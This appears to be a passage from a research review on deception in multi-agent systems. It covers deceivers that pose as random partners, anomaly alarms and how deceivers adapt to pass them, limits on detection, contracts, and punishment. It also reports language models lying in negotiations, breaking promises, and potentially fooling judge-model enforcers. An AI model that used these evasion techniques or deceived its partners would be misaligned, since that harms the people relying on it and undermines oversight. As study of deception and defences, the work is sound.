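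No algorithm can remove the response gap. Suppose two plans both earn 1 when nobody interferes, but a saboteur could ruin the first plan in one world and the second plan in another. If the saboteur always takes the harmless action, whatever the learner tells it to do, the two worlds produce identical data. The learner earns 1 in every episode and has no return regret, but it cannot tell which plan is safe. Sun and Wang prove that in such cases the security regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The danger is greatest if the designers stop the learning after a quiet period and deploy the final policy, because the lower bound on average returns applies to the learning process, not to the final policy alone.

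## Detecting a deceiver one cannot model

An agent with only one partner cannot check that partner's messages against messages from others. It can still compare the partner's behavior with the behavior it expected, but a deceiver that can predict those expectations may be able to meet them.

### How one agent models another

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) represents it as nested models and calls the number of layers an agent's *depth of mentalising*.

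- At depth −1, an agent reacts to events and has no model of anyone else.
- At depth 0, it assumes that its partner is at depth −1 and infers the partner's goals from its actions.
- At depth 1, it assumes that its partner is at depth 0, so it can predict how its own actions will change the partner's beliefs.

In general, an agent at depth k models its partner as an agent at depth k − 1.

Their main example is the *iterated ultimatum game*. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit and offers a receiver a share *a*, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, it gets *a* and the sender keeps 1 − *a*. If it rejects, both get nothing.

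A receiver at depth 0 considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two are selfish and value an accepted offer a at 1 − a − ψ, where the threshold ψ is 0.1 or 0.5. Selfish senders start near 0 and offer more after a rejection, so the receiver benefits from rejecting their early offers. Rejecting a random sender's offer does not affect its later offers, so the receiver's best reply is to accept every offer.

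A sender at depth 1 can work this out and pretend to be random. Suppose it opens with an offer of 0.5. In the model, a selfish sender chooses each offer with probability proportional to exp(10(1 − a − ψ)), so it offers 0.5 with probability 0.4%. A random sender makes that offer with probability 1/11, or 9%. If the receiver initially considered the three types equally likely, it now assigns a 91% probability to the sender being random.

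The sender can then cut its offers to 0.2. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.2 as anything else, so these offers do little to change the receiver's belief that the sender is random. If the receiver accepts every offer, it finishes with 2.7 and the sender with 9.3, whereas a random sender would have given the receiver about 6. In the simulations of Alon and colleagues, the receiver believed throughout the game that the deceiver was random, and the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on its threshold.

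### Why more evidence does not help

The receiver updates its beliefs correctly, but Bayes' rule can only move probability between the sender types the receiver already considers, and a sender at depth 1 is not among them. Alon and colleagues conclude that no agent can correctly infer the intentions of one that models more deeply than it does. To represent the deeper sender, the receiver would need a model of a sender that is modelling the receiver. That model would have to contain the receiver's own model of the sender, and so on without end.

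The argument assumes that beliefs are nested to a finite depth. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, adopted this assumption because agents with infinitely nested beliefs cannot be computed. They build beliefs from the bottom up and stop at a fixed level. They conclude that such an agent *could* fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, which is a weaker claim than that of Alon and colleagues, and they compare the self-reference problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. They also cite convergence results which suggest that agents can come close to optimal play, but leave open whether those results apply to their framework.

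The argument also concerns intentions, but an agent may predict behaviour without understanding the intention behind it. For example, a designer could add a fourth type to the receiver's list, a sender that makes one high offer followed by low ones. The receiver would then recognise the trick described above without knowing its purpose. However, a sender that knew the new list could look for a pattern still missing from it.

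Deeper modelling has a similar weakness, because a partner one level deeper would regain the advantage. It also requires a lot of computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that with M models at each level, an agent at level l must solve on the order of Mˡ planning problems. With three models per level, that is about 243 problems at level 5.

### An alarm for unexpected behaviour

A receiver can be 91% confident that its partner is random even if no type on its list fits the partner well. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, point out that such a probability compares the candidate models but does not show that any is correct. They instead test a single model by simulating what it would have done and comparing this with what the partner did. Their algorithm rejects the model if the difference would be too unlikely under it, which in their experiments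 meant a p-value below 0.01.

Alon and colleagues build a similar test into an agent with nested models. They call the result ℵ-IPOMDP. IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework, and ℵ (aleph) marks the types that lie outside the agent's models. In the ultimatum game, the agent makes two checks on every type on its list as play proceeds:

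1. **Behaviour.** The agent simulates many sequences of offers that the type might have made and compresses each with gzip, a standard file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. The partner's actual sequence passes if its compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ones.
2. **Reward.** The agent simulates the total reward it would have earned with that type. Its actual total must lie between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles.

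Raising δ or ω narrows the range the test accepts. If a type fails either check, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, the agent stops playing a best reply to its beliefs and switches to a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every later offer, a form of permanent retaliation called *grim trigger*.

Rejecting everything also hurts the receiver, but a sender that reasons more deeply than the receiver can foresee the rejections and has a reason to avoid triggering them. The threat works because the sender can predict the receiver, which is also what made the deception possible.

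### How the deceiver adapted

With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceiver still posed as random, but it varied its offers to pass the behaviour check and raised some of them to pass the reward check. Eventually it repeated itself too often and set off the alarm.

The reward check limits what a deceiver can take before it is detected. With ω = 0.3, the receiver's total after 11 rounds must be at least about 4.9. To reach the last round undetected, a deceiver must therefore give almost twice the 2.5 it had given by that point in the earlier example. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 would then gain, by its own valuation, only about 0.05 per round. This fits the simulations, in which that sender dealt with the receiver only when the checks were lax.

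An alarm can narrow the gap between the players and still leave the receiver worse off. Suppose it sounds after the receiver has accepted offers of 0.5 and 0.2. The sender finishes with 1.3 and the receiver with 0.7, so the ratio of their rewards falls from 3.4 to 1.9, but the receiver has 2 units less than it would have had without the alarm. Alon and colleagues found that some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no alarm.

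The threat also has no effect in the last round, when there are no later offers to reject. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the framework should account for last-minute betrayal. Fake incentive rewards could defeat the reward check, just as they could inflate ARCTIC's budget.

### A game with a hidden payoff table

The second experiment uses a zero-sum game, played for 12 rounds with one payoff table picked at random from two. A row player chooses Top or Bottom while a column player chooses Left, Middle or Right. The table lists the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses the same amounts.

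| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which payoff table applies, but the column player never does. The players see each other's moves but learn their payoffs only at the end.

Suppose Table 1 applies and the row player knows it. At depth −1, the row player treats the three columns as equally likely, so it plays Top, which is worth 2 on average, over Bottom, which is worth only 2/3. A column player at depth 0 infers from this choice that Table 1 applies and plays Middle, where it loses nothing.

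A row player at depth 1 opens with Bottom instead. The column player concludes that Table 2 applies and plays Left, expecting to lose nothing, but loses 4 points. In the simulations, this deception produced an average gap of 7 points between the players' rewards, close to the largest possible gap of 8 in a single round.

A column player at depth 2 recognizes the bluff, so when the row player chooses Bottom, the column player answers with Right and wins 2. The row player cannot model this reply as deliberate, so it attributes the reply to random variation and keeps losing.

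Alon and colleagues gave the alarm to this row player, which was itself a deceiver facing a better deceiver. Because the payoffs were hidden, it could check only its partner's behaviour, by comparing how often the partner chose each column with what its models predicted. When the alarm went off, the row player switched to minimax play, which in Table 1 means choosing Top, since Top never yields less than 0. An honest row player would also choose Top. The column player then moved to Middle, and both received 0.

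The row player knew the table and could have secured 0 from the start by playing honestly, so it did not need an alarm to protect itself. The alarm let it try deception first and switch to honest play when that failed. The column player in the first deception had no such safe move, because it did not know which table was in force. The experiment does not show how well an alarm would have protected the column player.

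### When the alarm is wrong

An honest partner can also fail these checks. With ω = 0.3, a type passes the reward check only if the total lies between the 30th and 70th percentiles, so a genuinely random sender would fail a single check more than half the time. The overall risk is higher because the agent repeats the checks and never restores a type it has ruled out. In the simulations, strict settings sharply reduced what the receiver earned from random senders, because the receiver rejected offers from a partner that could not respond to the threat.

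Short games make the problem worse. If the receiver compared frequencies instead of compression ratios and required each of the 11 possible offers to appear at least once in 12 rounds, fewer than one in a thousand random senders would pass. Alon and colleagues therefore let the tolerance of their frequency check vary with the round.

If two honest agents both have alarms, one false alarm can end their cooperation. The agent that wrongly suspects its partner starts to retaliate. The partner did not expect this behaviour from any type on its own list, so its alarm sounds too, and both then retaliate permanently. A partner that is merely unusual could start this. An agent at depth k expects a partner at exactly depth k − 1, so a simpler partner can set off the alarm. An unusually generous partner can also set it off, because the reward check has an upper limit as well. A designer could remove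 that limit, though Alon and colleagues warn that generosity may be part of a trick.

The running Prisoner's Dilemma gives an idea of the cost. Suppose an agent cooperates for 100 rounds unless its alarm sounds at the start, in which case both players defect throughout. A false alarm with a cooperative partner costs the agent 50, and a missed deceiver that always defects costs it 25. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a deceiver. If 5% of partners are deceivers, the expected loss is

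0.95 × 50α + 0.05 × 25β = 47.5α + 1.25β.

Without an alarm, no honest partners are accused (α = 0) and all deceivers are missed (β = 1), so the loss is 1.25. An alarm with α = 10% and β = 20% raises the loss to 5. An alarm that misses 20% of deceivers lowers the loss only if it falsely accuses no more than about 2% of honest partners. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which could reduce the number of deceivers, but it shows why an alarm can do more harm than good when most partners are honest.

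A designer cannot simply choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. The agent can estimate α by simulating the types it knows, but estimating β would require examples of the deceiver, which by assumption it cannot model. Alon and colleagues also found that the settings that worked best against one deceiver did not work best against the other or with a random sender. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response to weak evidence. If the agents can communicate, a warning might be enough.

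### Probing a partner or talking to it

The alarm is passive, so it can test only the behaviour that ordinary play reveals. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found that this seriously weakened their own test. Against partners that adapted to the other player, the test usually accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones, because the wrong models differed from the real partner only in situations that never arose. Accuracy improved significantly when the testing agent played at random.

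Chelărescu suggests more deliberate probing, in which an agent repeatedly tests its partner's policy and classifies the partner by its responses. This assumes that a transgressor always remains one. The review cites *Environment Probing Interaction Policies* (2019) for this idea, but that paper's method probes environments and does not test whether another agent is honest. It trains one policy to gather information that makes an environment's transitions easier to predict, and another to use that information in a task.

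Chelărescu objects that probing for deception would be "highly unethical", because the tester would have to create enticing opportunities to deceive to see whether the partner took them. Less provocative probes are possible, such as rejecting an acceptable offer to see what follows. But a partner's willingness to exploit others may show only when it stands to gain, so a probe that offers no temptation may miss it.

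Probing has practical problems too. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a single defection against tit-for-tat reduces an agent's total payoff by 1/2 over two rounds, and a less forgiving partner might never cooperate again. A deceiver that suspects a test can pass up the chance to deceive. Learning agents also change, so a result, good or bad, may not stay true, contrary to what Chelărescu's proposal assumes.

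As an alternative, Chelărescu proposes classifying a partner through conversation, which would take few resources and be less intrusive. The idea comes from *An Agent for Deception Detection in Discussion Based Environments* (Azaria, Richardson and Kraus, 2014), which studied human deceivers. In its game, three villagers and a pirate have found treasure, and nobody knows anyone else's role. They talk using structured sentences, and then the villagers vote. If a majority names the pirate, the villagers share the treasure. Otherwise, the pirate takes it all.

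The researchers built a program that took the place of one villager. It had learned from earlier games how liars accuse, deny and agree, and how to avoid suspicion. Groups with the program caught the pirate 43.7% of the time. All-human groups caught the pirate 27.5% of the time, little better than the 26% expected from random voting. In a version that gave the pirate more reason to talk, the figures were 39.7% with the program and 26.5% without it.

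The pirate still escaped more than half the time. Every group contained exactly one pirate, so the experiment could not measure how often the program would cast suspicion in a group with no deceiver. Chelărescu's ethical concern also applies at least partly to this kind of conversation, because Azaria and colleagues did not tell the players about the program, and the players assumed that everyone was human.

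*Should I Trust You?* (2025) presents a newer detector for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. The detector translates each proposed agreement into logical form, estimates what it would be worth to the players, and combines this estimate with features of the text. The paper reports high precision, meaning that most of the messages the detector flags are deceptive, whereas a detector based on a language model flagged many truthful messages. High precision limits false accusations, but a detector can achieve it while missing many lies.

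### What a guarantee on detection would require

Guaranteeing detection requires proven upper limits on both the false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β, and the limit on β must hold for a deceiver that knows the test and adapts to it. None of these detectors has such a proof. The percentile checks of Alon and colleagues roughly fix each check's false-alarm rate, provided the partner is one of the listed types and the models are accurate, but nothing limits how often they miss deception. The guarantees of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe how their test statistic behaves as the interaction grows long, but they don't limit how often a strategic partner can pass the test.

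As Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) recall in *Illusory Attacks*, no test can do better than guessing if honest and deceptive behaviour have the same probability distribution. More generally, let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of behaviour give to any event. The event that the alarm sounds has probability α with an honest partner and 1 − β with a deceiver, so

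α + β ≥ 1 − D.

If D is 0.1, a test with 5% false alarms must miss at least 85% of deceivers. A deceiver chooses its own behaviour and so has some control over D. No test can have low error rates against every possible deceiver, so a guarantee would have to exclude those that behave almost exactly like honest agents. Excluding them may be acceptable if they can do little harm, but not if they are like Sun and Wang's saboteur, which can act harmlessly for as long as anyone is testing it.

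Testing forecasters raises a related difficulty. Suppose someone claims to know the probability of rain each day, and a tester wants to expose impostors without rejecting real experts. According to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), Sandroni and Shmaya proved that this is impossible for a broad class of tests that use only the forecasts and the weather that followed. If such a test is likely to pass a real expert whatever process governs the weather, an impostor who knows nothing about that process can also produce forecasts that are likely to pass.

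Two papers avoid this result. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test outside that class that accepts the true theory with probability 1 and that an impostor cannot manipulate. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* uses only forecasts and outcomes but restricts the processes the tester must allow for. These theorems do not directly cover opponents in a game, who can influence the outcomes, but they suggest that a tester may have to assume something about how honest agents behave. A tester that does so risks rejecting honest agents that behave differently.

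A system may not need to identify liars if there are enough decisions and it knows the pattern of honest reports. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) considers agents that report private preferences in many independent copies of the same decision. Each agent must make its reports match the known frequency of those preferences.

For example, suppose two agents decide every day who will clean the aquifer, and each finds cleaning especially burdensome on half of the days. Without a limit, both would claim every day that it was especially burdensome. If each may make that claim on only half of the days, a lie uses up a claim that the agent will want later, when cleaning really is burdensome. Jackson and Sonnenschein argue that each agent then does best by being as truthful as its quota allows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball,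 Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one of their bounds and confirms that the fraction of lies approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

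## Making honesty pay: contracts, punishment and reputation

A quota penalizes lying, but most messages between agents carry no such penalty. Game theorists call communication *cheap talk* when it doesn't directly affect payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be verified. It achieves nothing in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, since an agent that promises to cooperate still earns more by defecting. Cheap talk can convey some information when agents' interests overlap more, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much.

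### How much cheap talk can convey

Suppose one agent in Cleanup can see the aquifer and another decides how much to clean. The waste level t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its amount of cleaning, a, to match t. The sender wants b more than that, because it eats apples while the other cleans. Their losses are

- (a − t)² for the receiver
- (a − t − b)² for the sender.

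If the receiver believed every report, the sender would add b to the true level t. The receiver would learn to subtract b, and the sender would then add more. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains t. The receiver's best reply is the middle of that interval.

At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two replies, so its ideal action t + b lies halfway between them. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, and N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.05, at most three intervals fit: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1.

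If the intervals have lengths ℓ, the receiver's expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12, and the sender's is b² higher. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in language models, uses these losses for comparison and also checks whether a model reveals more than a self-interested sender would in equilibrium. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for each bias.

| Bias b | Distinct messages | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sender's loss if it were always truthful and believed |
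|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.101 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.0625 |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the sender cannot convey any information. Even at lower biases, there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message.

An audience can make a sender's messages less informative. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) adds witnesses to the model. In one of its examples, a witness raises the sender's effective bias from δ to δ + δ². When δ = 0.08, this reduces the number of distinct messages from three to two.

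In these equilibria the messages are vague but accurate, so the receiver holds no false beliefs, and on average it does at least as well as it would by ignoring them. This protection depends on the receiver knowing the bias and on both agents playing the equilibrium, which learning agents may not do. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) finds that once the bias passes a small threshold, reinforcement learners do not settle on any of these equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, their policies kept cycling.

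The last column of the table shows that the sender is also worse off because it lacks credibility. With b = 0.05, it would cut its loss from 0.018 to 0.0025 if it could commit to telling the truth. Both agents therefore have a reason to want lies penalized.

### Paying for true reports

A sender can gain credibility by visibly giving something up. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies senders that can destroy some of their own wealth as they speak, which makes additional equilibria possible. Kartik proves that the set of equilibria changes continuously as the maximum amount a sender can destroy shrinks to zero, so a small sacrifice adds little.

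A fine for false reports is less wasteful, because an honest sender never pays it. Suppose the true waste level comes to light later and the sender then pays k per unit of exaggeration. If the receiver trusts the report, a sender that exaggerates by x loses (x − b)² + kx. The sender then does best by reporting truthfully if k is at least 2b, so with b = 0.05 a rate of 0.1 is enough. With a fine of kx² instead, the sender would still exaggerate by b/(1 + k), because the fine for very small lies would be almost zero.

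Often the truth is never revealed. *Peer prediction* schemes then pay each agent according to how its report compares with another agent's. Suppose two agents each observe an aquifer that contains waste half the time, and each observation is correct with probability 0.8. Each agent receives a payment M if their reports match. An agent that sees waste expects an honest partner to report waste with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so it expects to earn 0.68M by telling the truth and 0.32M by lying. If lying also brings a private gain G, the agent does better by telling the truth when 0.36M > G. For a gain of 3 apples, M must be more than 8.3 apples.

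The calculation assumes that the other reporter is honest. Honesty is an equilibrium of this scheme, but the agents earn more by lying together. If both report waste every time without looking, their reports always match, and each earns M instead of 0.68M.

The designer also needs to know how common waste is, in order to give larger rewards for matches on rare reports. Without this correction, if the aquifer is dirty only 10% of the time, an agent that sees waste should expect its partner to report clear water with probability 0.62, so it gets more reward by reporting clear water too. Like voting over messages, the scheme cannot help when only one agent can see the aquifer.

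### Contracts between learning agents

Agents can agree in advance to transfer reward based on their actions rather than their words. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a contracting stage to a Markov game. A *contract* is a rule that assigns each agent a transfer of reward for every combination of state and joint action. The transfers always add up to zero across agents. A contract can also include a transfer on signing.

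1. One agent, chosen in advance, proposes a contract.
2. The other agents accept or reject it. A single rejection is enough to cancel it, and the agents then play the original game.
3. If everyone accepts, the contract stays in force for the whole game. The agents remain free to take any action, but the environment makes the transfers automatically.

An agent cannot break such a contract. It can defect, but it pays whatever the contract prescribes for defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far (R = 3/4, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 1/4), suppose that an agent that defects against a cooperator must pay it 1/2. The payoffs become:

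| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Agent defects | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Cooperating now yields 1/4 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. An agent that signs and cooperates is guaranteed at least 1/2, twice its minimax value in the original game, so it doesn't need to trust its partner or predict the partner's behaviour, as long as the transfer is actually made.

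This commitment distinguishes contracts from gifts and from LIO's incentive rewards, which the sender can stop once the other agent has cooperated. Contracts can also support an arrangement that helps one agent but harms another, because the first can compensate the second. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that would not agree to clean for nothing might well agree to do it for a fee.

### The theorem on optimal equilibria

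Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts achieves the highest possible total return. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, no agent could gain by changing its own policy from any state onwards, including states that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat never to clean even when a contract would make cleaning profitable.

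The proof depends on how much the proposer can demand. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 1/4 without a contract, and mutual cooperation yields 3/2 in total. The other agent will reject any contract that leaves it with less than 1/4, so the proposer can get at most 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. It gets this much by proposing a contract that fines defection and charges the other agent 1/2 for signing. Since the proposer keeps everything above the others' no-contract payoffs, it does best by making the total as large as possible.

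For games with many states, the proof uses a contract that assigns each agent a jointly optimal policy and fines any agent that departs from it. The fine is R_max/(1 − γ), where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. To fix the proof, the contract should allow a fine at least twice as large, because departing could give an agent the best reward at every step instead of the worst, a difference of 2R_max/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward.

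In equilibrium, a contract leaves no agent worse off, but only the proposer can end up better off. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair. They suggest that designers limit the size of transfers, though this may reduce the agents' total reward.

The responder's protection also depends on knowing its own no-contract payoff. If the proposer convinced it that this payoff was 0 instead of 1/4, the responder would pay up to 3/4 to sign. Paying the full 3/4 would leave it with 0, so it would lose its entire minimax value because of a false belief about the no-contract game, which was never played.

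The theorem also assumes full observation, because the contract must identify who deviated. If the next state always reveals the culprit, the contract can depend on states alone, but someone still has to observe them. The theorem further assumes that only one agent proposes contracts. If two agents can, one may steer the game towards a situation that strengthens its position when the other later makes a proposal, and the equilibrium can be wasteful.

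### What the contracting agents learned

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five main games with two, four and eight agents, running each setup five times. They designed the contracts by hand and left the agents to choose one number. In Cleanup, this was the amount, up to 0.2, that the other agents jointly paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, it was the charge, up to 10, for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby.

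In the Emergency Merge game, an ambulance behind a line of slow cars loses 100 in reward for every step it is delayed, while each car loses only 1. The cars have no reason to hold back unless the ambulance transfers some of its reward to them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracting agents reached the best possible total reward at every group size, but agents that could only give gifts did not. Standard training with contracts fell short in larger versions of Cleanup and Harvest, probably because an agent cannot judge a proposed contract until it has learned how the game would go under it, so the proposer may settle early on a poor one.

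The researchers therefore split training into two phases. The agents first played under random contracts and learned what each contract was worth, then learned which ones to propose and accept. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, this method almost always matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the agents had so much room that they hardly faced a dilemma and separate selfish training did best.

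These results support the basic idea more than the theorem. The contracts tested had only one adjustable number, while the proof requires a rich set of contracts, and researchers who already understood each dilemma chose what that number would control. However, a well-chosen contract can be harder to game than a learned incentive. LIO agents came to reward a partner whose cleaning beam missed, which a contract that rewards only waste removal would not do.

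### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

In many settings, the environment will not carry out the transfers. The seven-player board game Diplomacy is built around this problem. Each player commands armies and fleets on a map of Europe and tries to control a majority of the provinces marked as supply centres. A unit usually needs support from another unit to overcome resistance, and that support can come from a different player. The players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

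Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave existing Diplomacy programs a way to make agreements about the next turn. The programs exchanged structured offers, whereas CICERO negotiates in ordinary language. One protocol let two players agree on peace, meaning that neither would attack the other's units or supply centres, and a second protocol let them agree on exact moves for both sides. The programs simulated how the next turn might go under each possible deal and looked for deals that balanced the two players' gains.

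When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not, though their largest advantage under the peace protocol was 56%. Kramár and colleagues then made agreements non-binding and introduced *deviators*, which could break them. The more sophisticated kind accepted a deal, assumed that its partner would honour it, and chose its own best move even if that broke the deal. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that kept their agreements.

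The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced its advantage but did not always eliminate it. Others, called *sanctioning agents*, went further and tried to lower the deviator's chance of winning as well as raise their own. For each possible outcome, a sanctioning agent compared

V_own − αV_deviator,

where V is a player's estimated chance of winning and α = 1. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won less often than they did.

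Those deviators broke agreements whenever they expected even a slight gain, so they provoked punishment early. Kramár and colleagues therefore tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively.

| | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
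| Agreements kept by the tuned deviator | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Advantage in win rate over sanctioning agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment thus removed nearly all of the gain from breaking agreements. If each game has one winner, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. The exact figure is uncertain, because with about 40,000 games per setting, chance alone typically shifts a win rate of this size by about 1.2% of its value. Choosing the best of several settings also favours those that did well by chance. But some remaining gain is plausible because there is little time left to retaliate late in the game, which is also why ARCTIC agents are vulnerable in their final rounds.

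Agents also lose reward when they punish others. If many agents break agreements, a sanctioning agent may do better by overlooking breaches, or by committing some itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not quite at one, so further learning could weaken the sanctioning that kept the other agents honest.

In Diplomacy, everyone sees every move, so a victim always knows who broke an agreement. Punishment deters less when breaches can go unnoticed. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, one round of punishment reduces a defector's payoff by twice what it gained from defecting, so it deters only if the victim notices more than half of all breaches. A longer punishment can make up for weaker detection, but it also does more harm when an accusation is false.

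### Contracts that language models write

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied language models that negotiate their own contracts. Two copies of a model play on a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over.

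The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without contracts, they failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises across six models released in 2025. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Not all of these failures were betrayals, since a player may have run out of chips.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into structured data. Once both players had approved the data, a program carried out the agreement. A player that couldn't make a payment it owed scored zero for the game. In a second version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model reread the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

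Coded contracts raised the players' combined reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, the share of games in which both reached the goal was:

- 61% without a contract
- 79% with a coded contract
- 46% with a contract in ordinary language.

The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few, so the players still needed to trade. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further deals as players with coded contracts. When they declined a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the coded group. An agreement can therefore do harm even when nobody breaks it, if the parties think it covers more than it does.

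On unequal boards, where one player could reach the goal alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Other contracts let players promise each other points for reaching the goal. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player received any points under such a contract, so terms that are reliably enforced can still be unfair.

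### When the enforcer can be fooled

Wyse and colleagues report that their judge model was highly accurate. But they tested it on copies of the same model negotiating with each other, and no player had been trained to mislead it. In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, the enforcer was part of the simulation and saw everything, so deceiving it was impossible.

A deceived enforcer can leave an honest agent worse off than having no contract. Suppose a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma contract above tricks the enforcer into swapping the two agents' roles. The honest cooperator, which earned 0 from the game, is then fined 1/2, while the defector receives 1 + 1/2. The cooperator ends up 3/4 below its original minimax value. Without the contract, it would have been only 1/4 below.

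If the deception succeeds with probability e, the two expected payoffs are

- 1/2 − e for the cooperator
- 1/2 + e for the defector.

For e below 1/4, the cooperator still expects more than its original minimax value of 1/4, and an agent that defects against a cooperator still expects less than the 3/4 it would get by cooperating. Both protections fail above 1/4, so this contract tolerates a fairly unreliable enforcer. The contract in the general proof tolerates much less error. With γ = 0.99, its fine equals 100 rounds of the largest possible reward, so one wrongful fine could cancel everything an agent earns in the game.

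### Lying, bargaining and reputation

If no one enforces honesty and two agents won't meet again, a liar might still lose future business with others. Wyse and colleagues doubt that this risk will restrain AI agents, because anyone can start or shut down an agent at will, and it may never build a stable reputation.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured lying and a form of reputation in negotiations between 13 language models. The scenarios came from business school courses and included job offers, a licensing deal and haggling over the price of a service. A judge model with access to each side's private instructions counted materially false claims. Gemini-3-Pro made about 0.40 such claims per message, GPT-5.2 about 0.34 and Grok-4 about 0.11.

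Some models lied far more when price was the only issue. o4-mini-high lied at a rate of 0.06 in negotiations over several issues and 0.47 in price bargaining. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling relies on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or rival quotes. The parties' interests are also directly opposed in price bargaining, and cheap talk should convey the least information when interests are opposed.

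The researchers analysed 3,270 agreements to see whether lying was associated with better deals. Each agreement covered several issues and left both sides better off than walking away would have. The researchers compared the two sides' behaviour within each negotiation and adjusted for the scenario and the models involved.

| Difference between the two sides | Associated change in share of the joint gain |
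|---|---|
| One more lie per message | +3.2 percentage points |
| Lie rate higher by one standard deviation | +1.9 percentage points |
| Reputation higher by one standard deviation | −1.8 percentage points |

The side that lied more than its opponent tended to get a slightly larger share, and the side with the better reputation tended to get a slightly smaller one. Neither result shows causation. A model that bargains hard in a particular negotiation may both lie more and concede less, and its firmness could explain the larger share even if lying had no effect.

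The reputation score was a judge model's rating of one transcript for integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. An agent that accepts a smaller share may look more collaborative, so the smaller share could have produced the better score. Later partners never saw the scores, so the experiment did not test whether a bad reputation makes a liar lose future deals. Testing that would require giving each model's record to its next partner.

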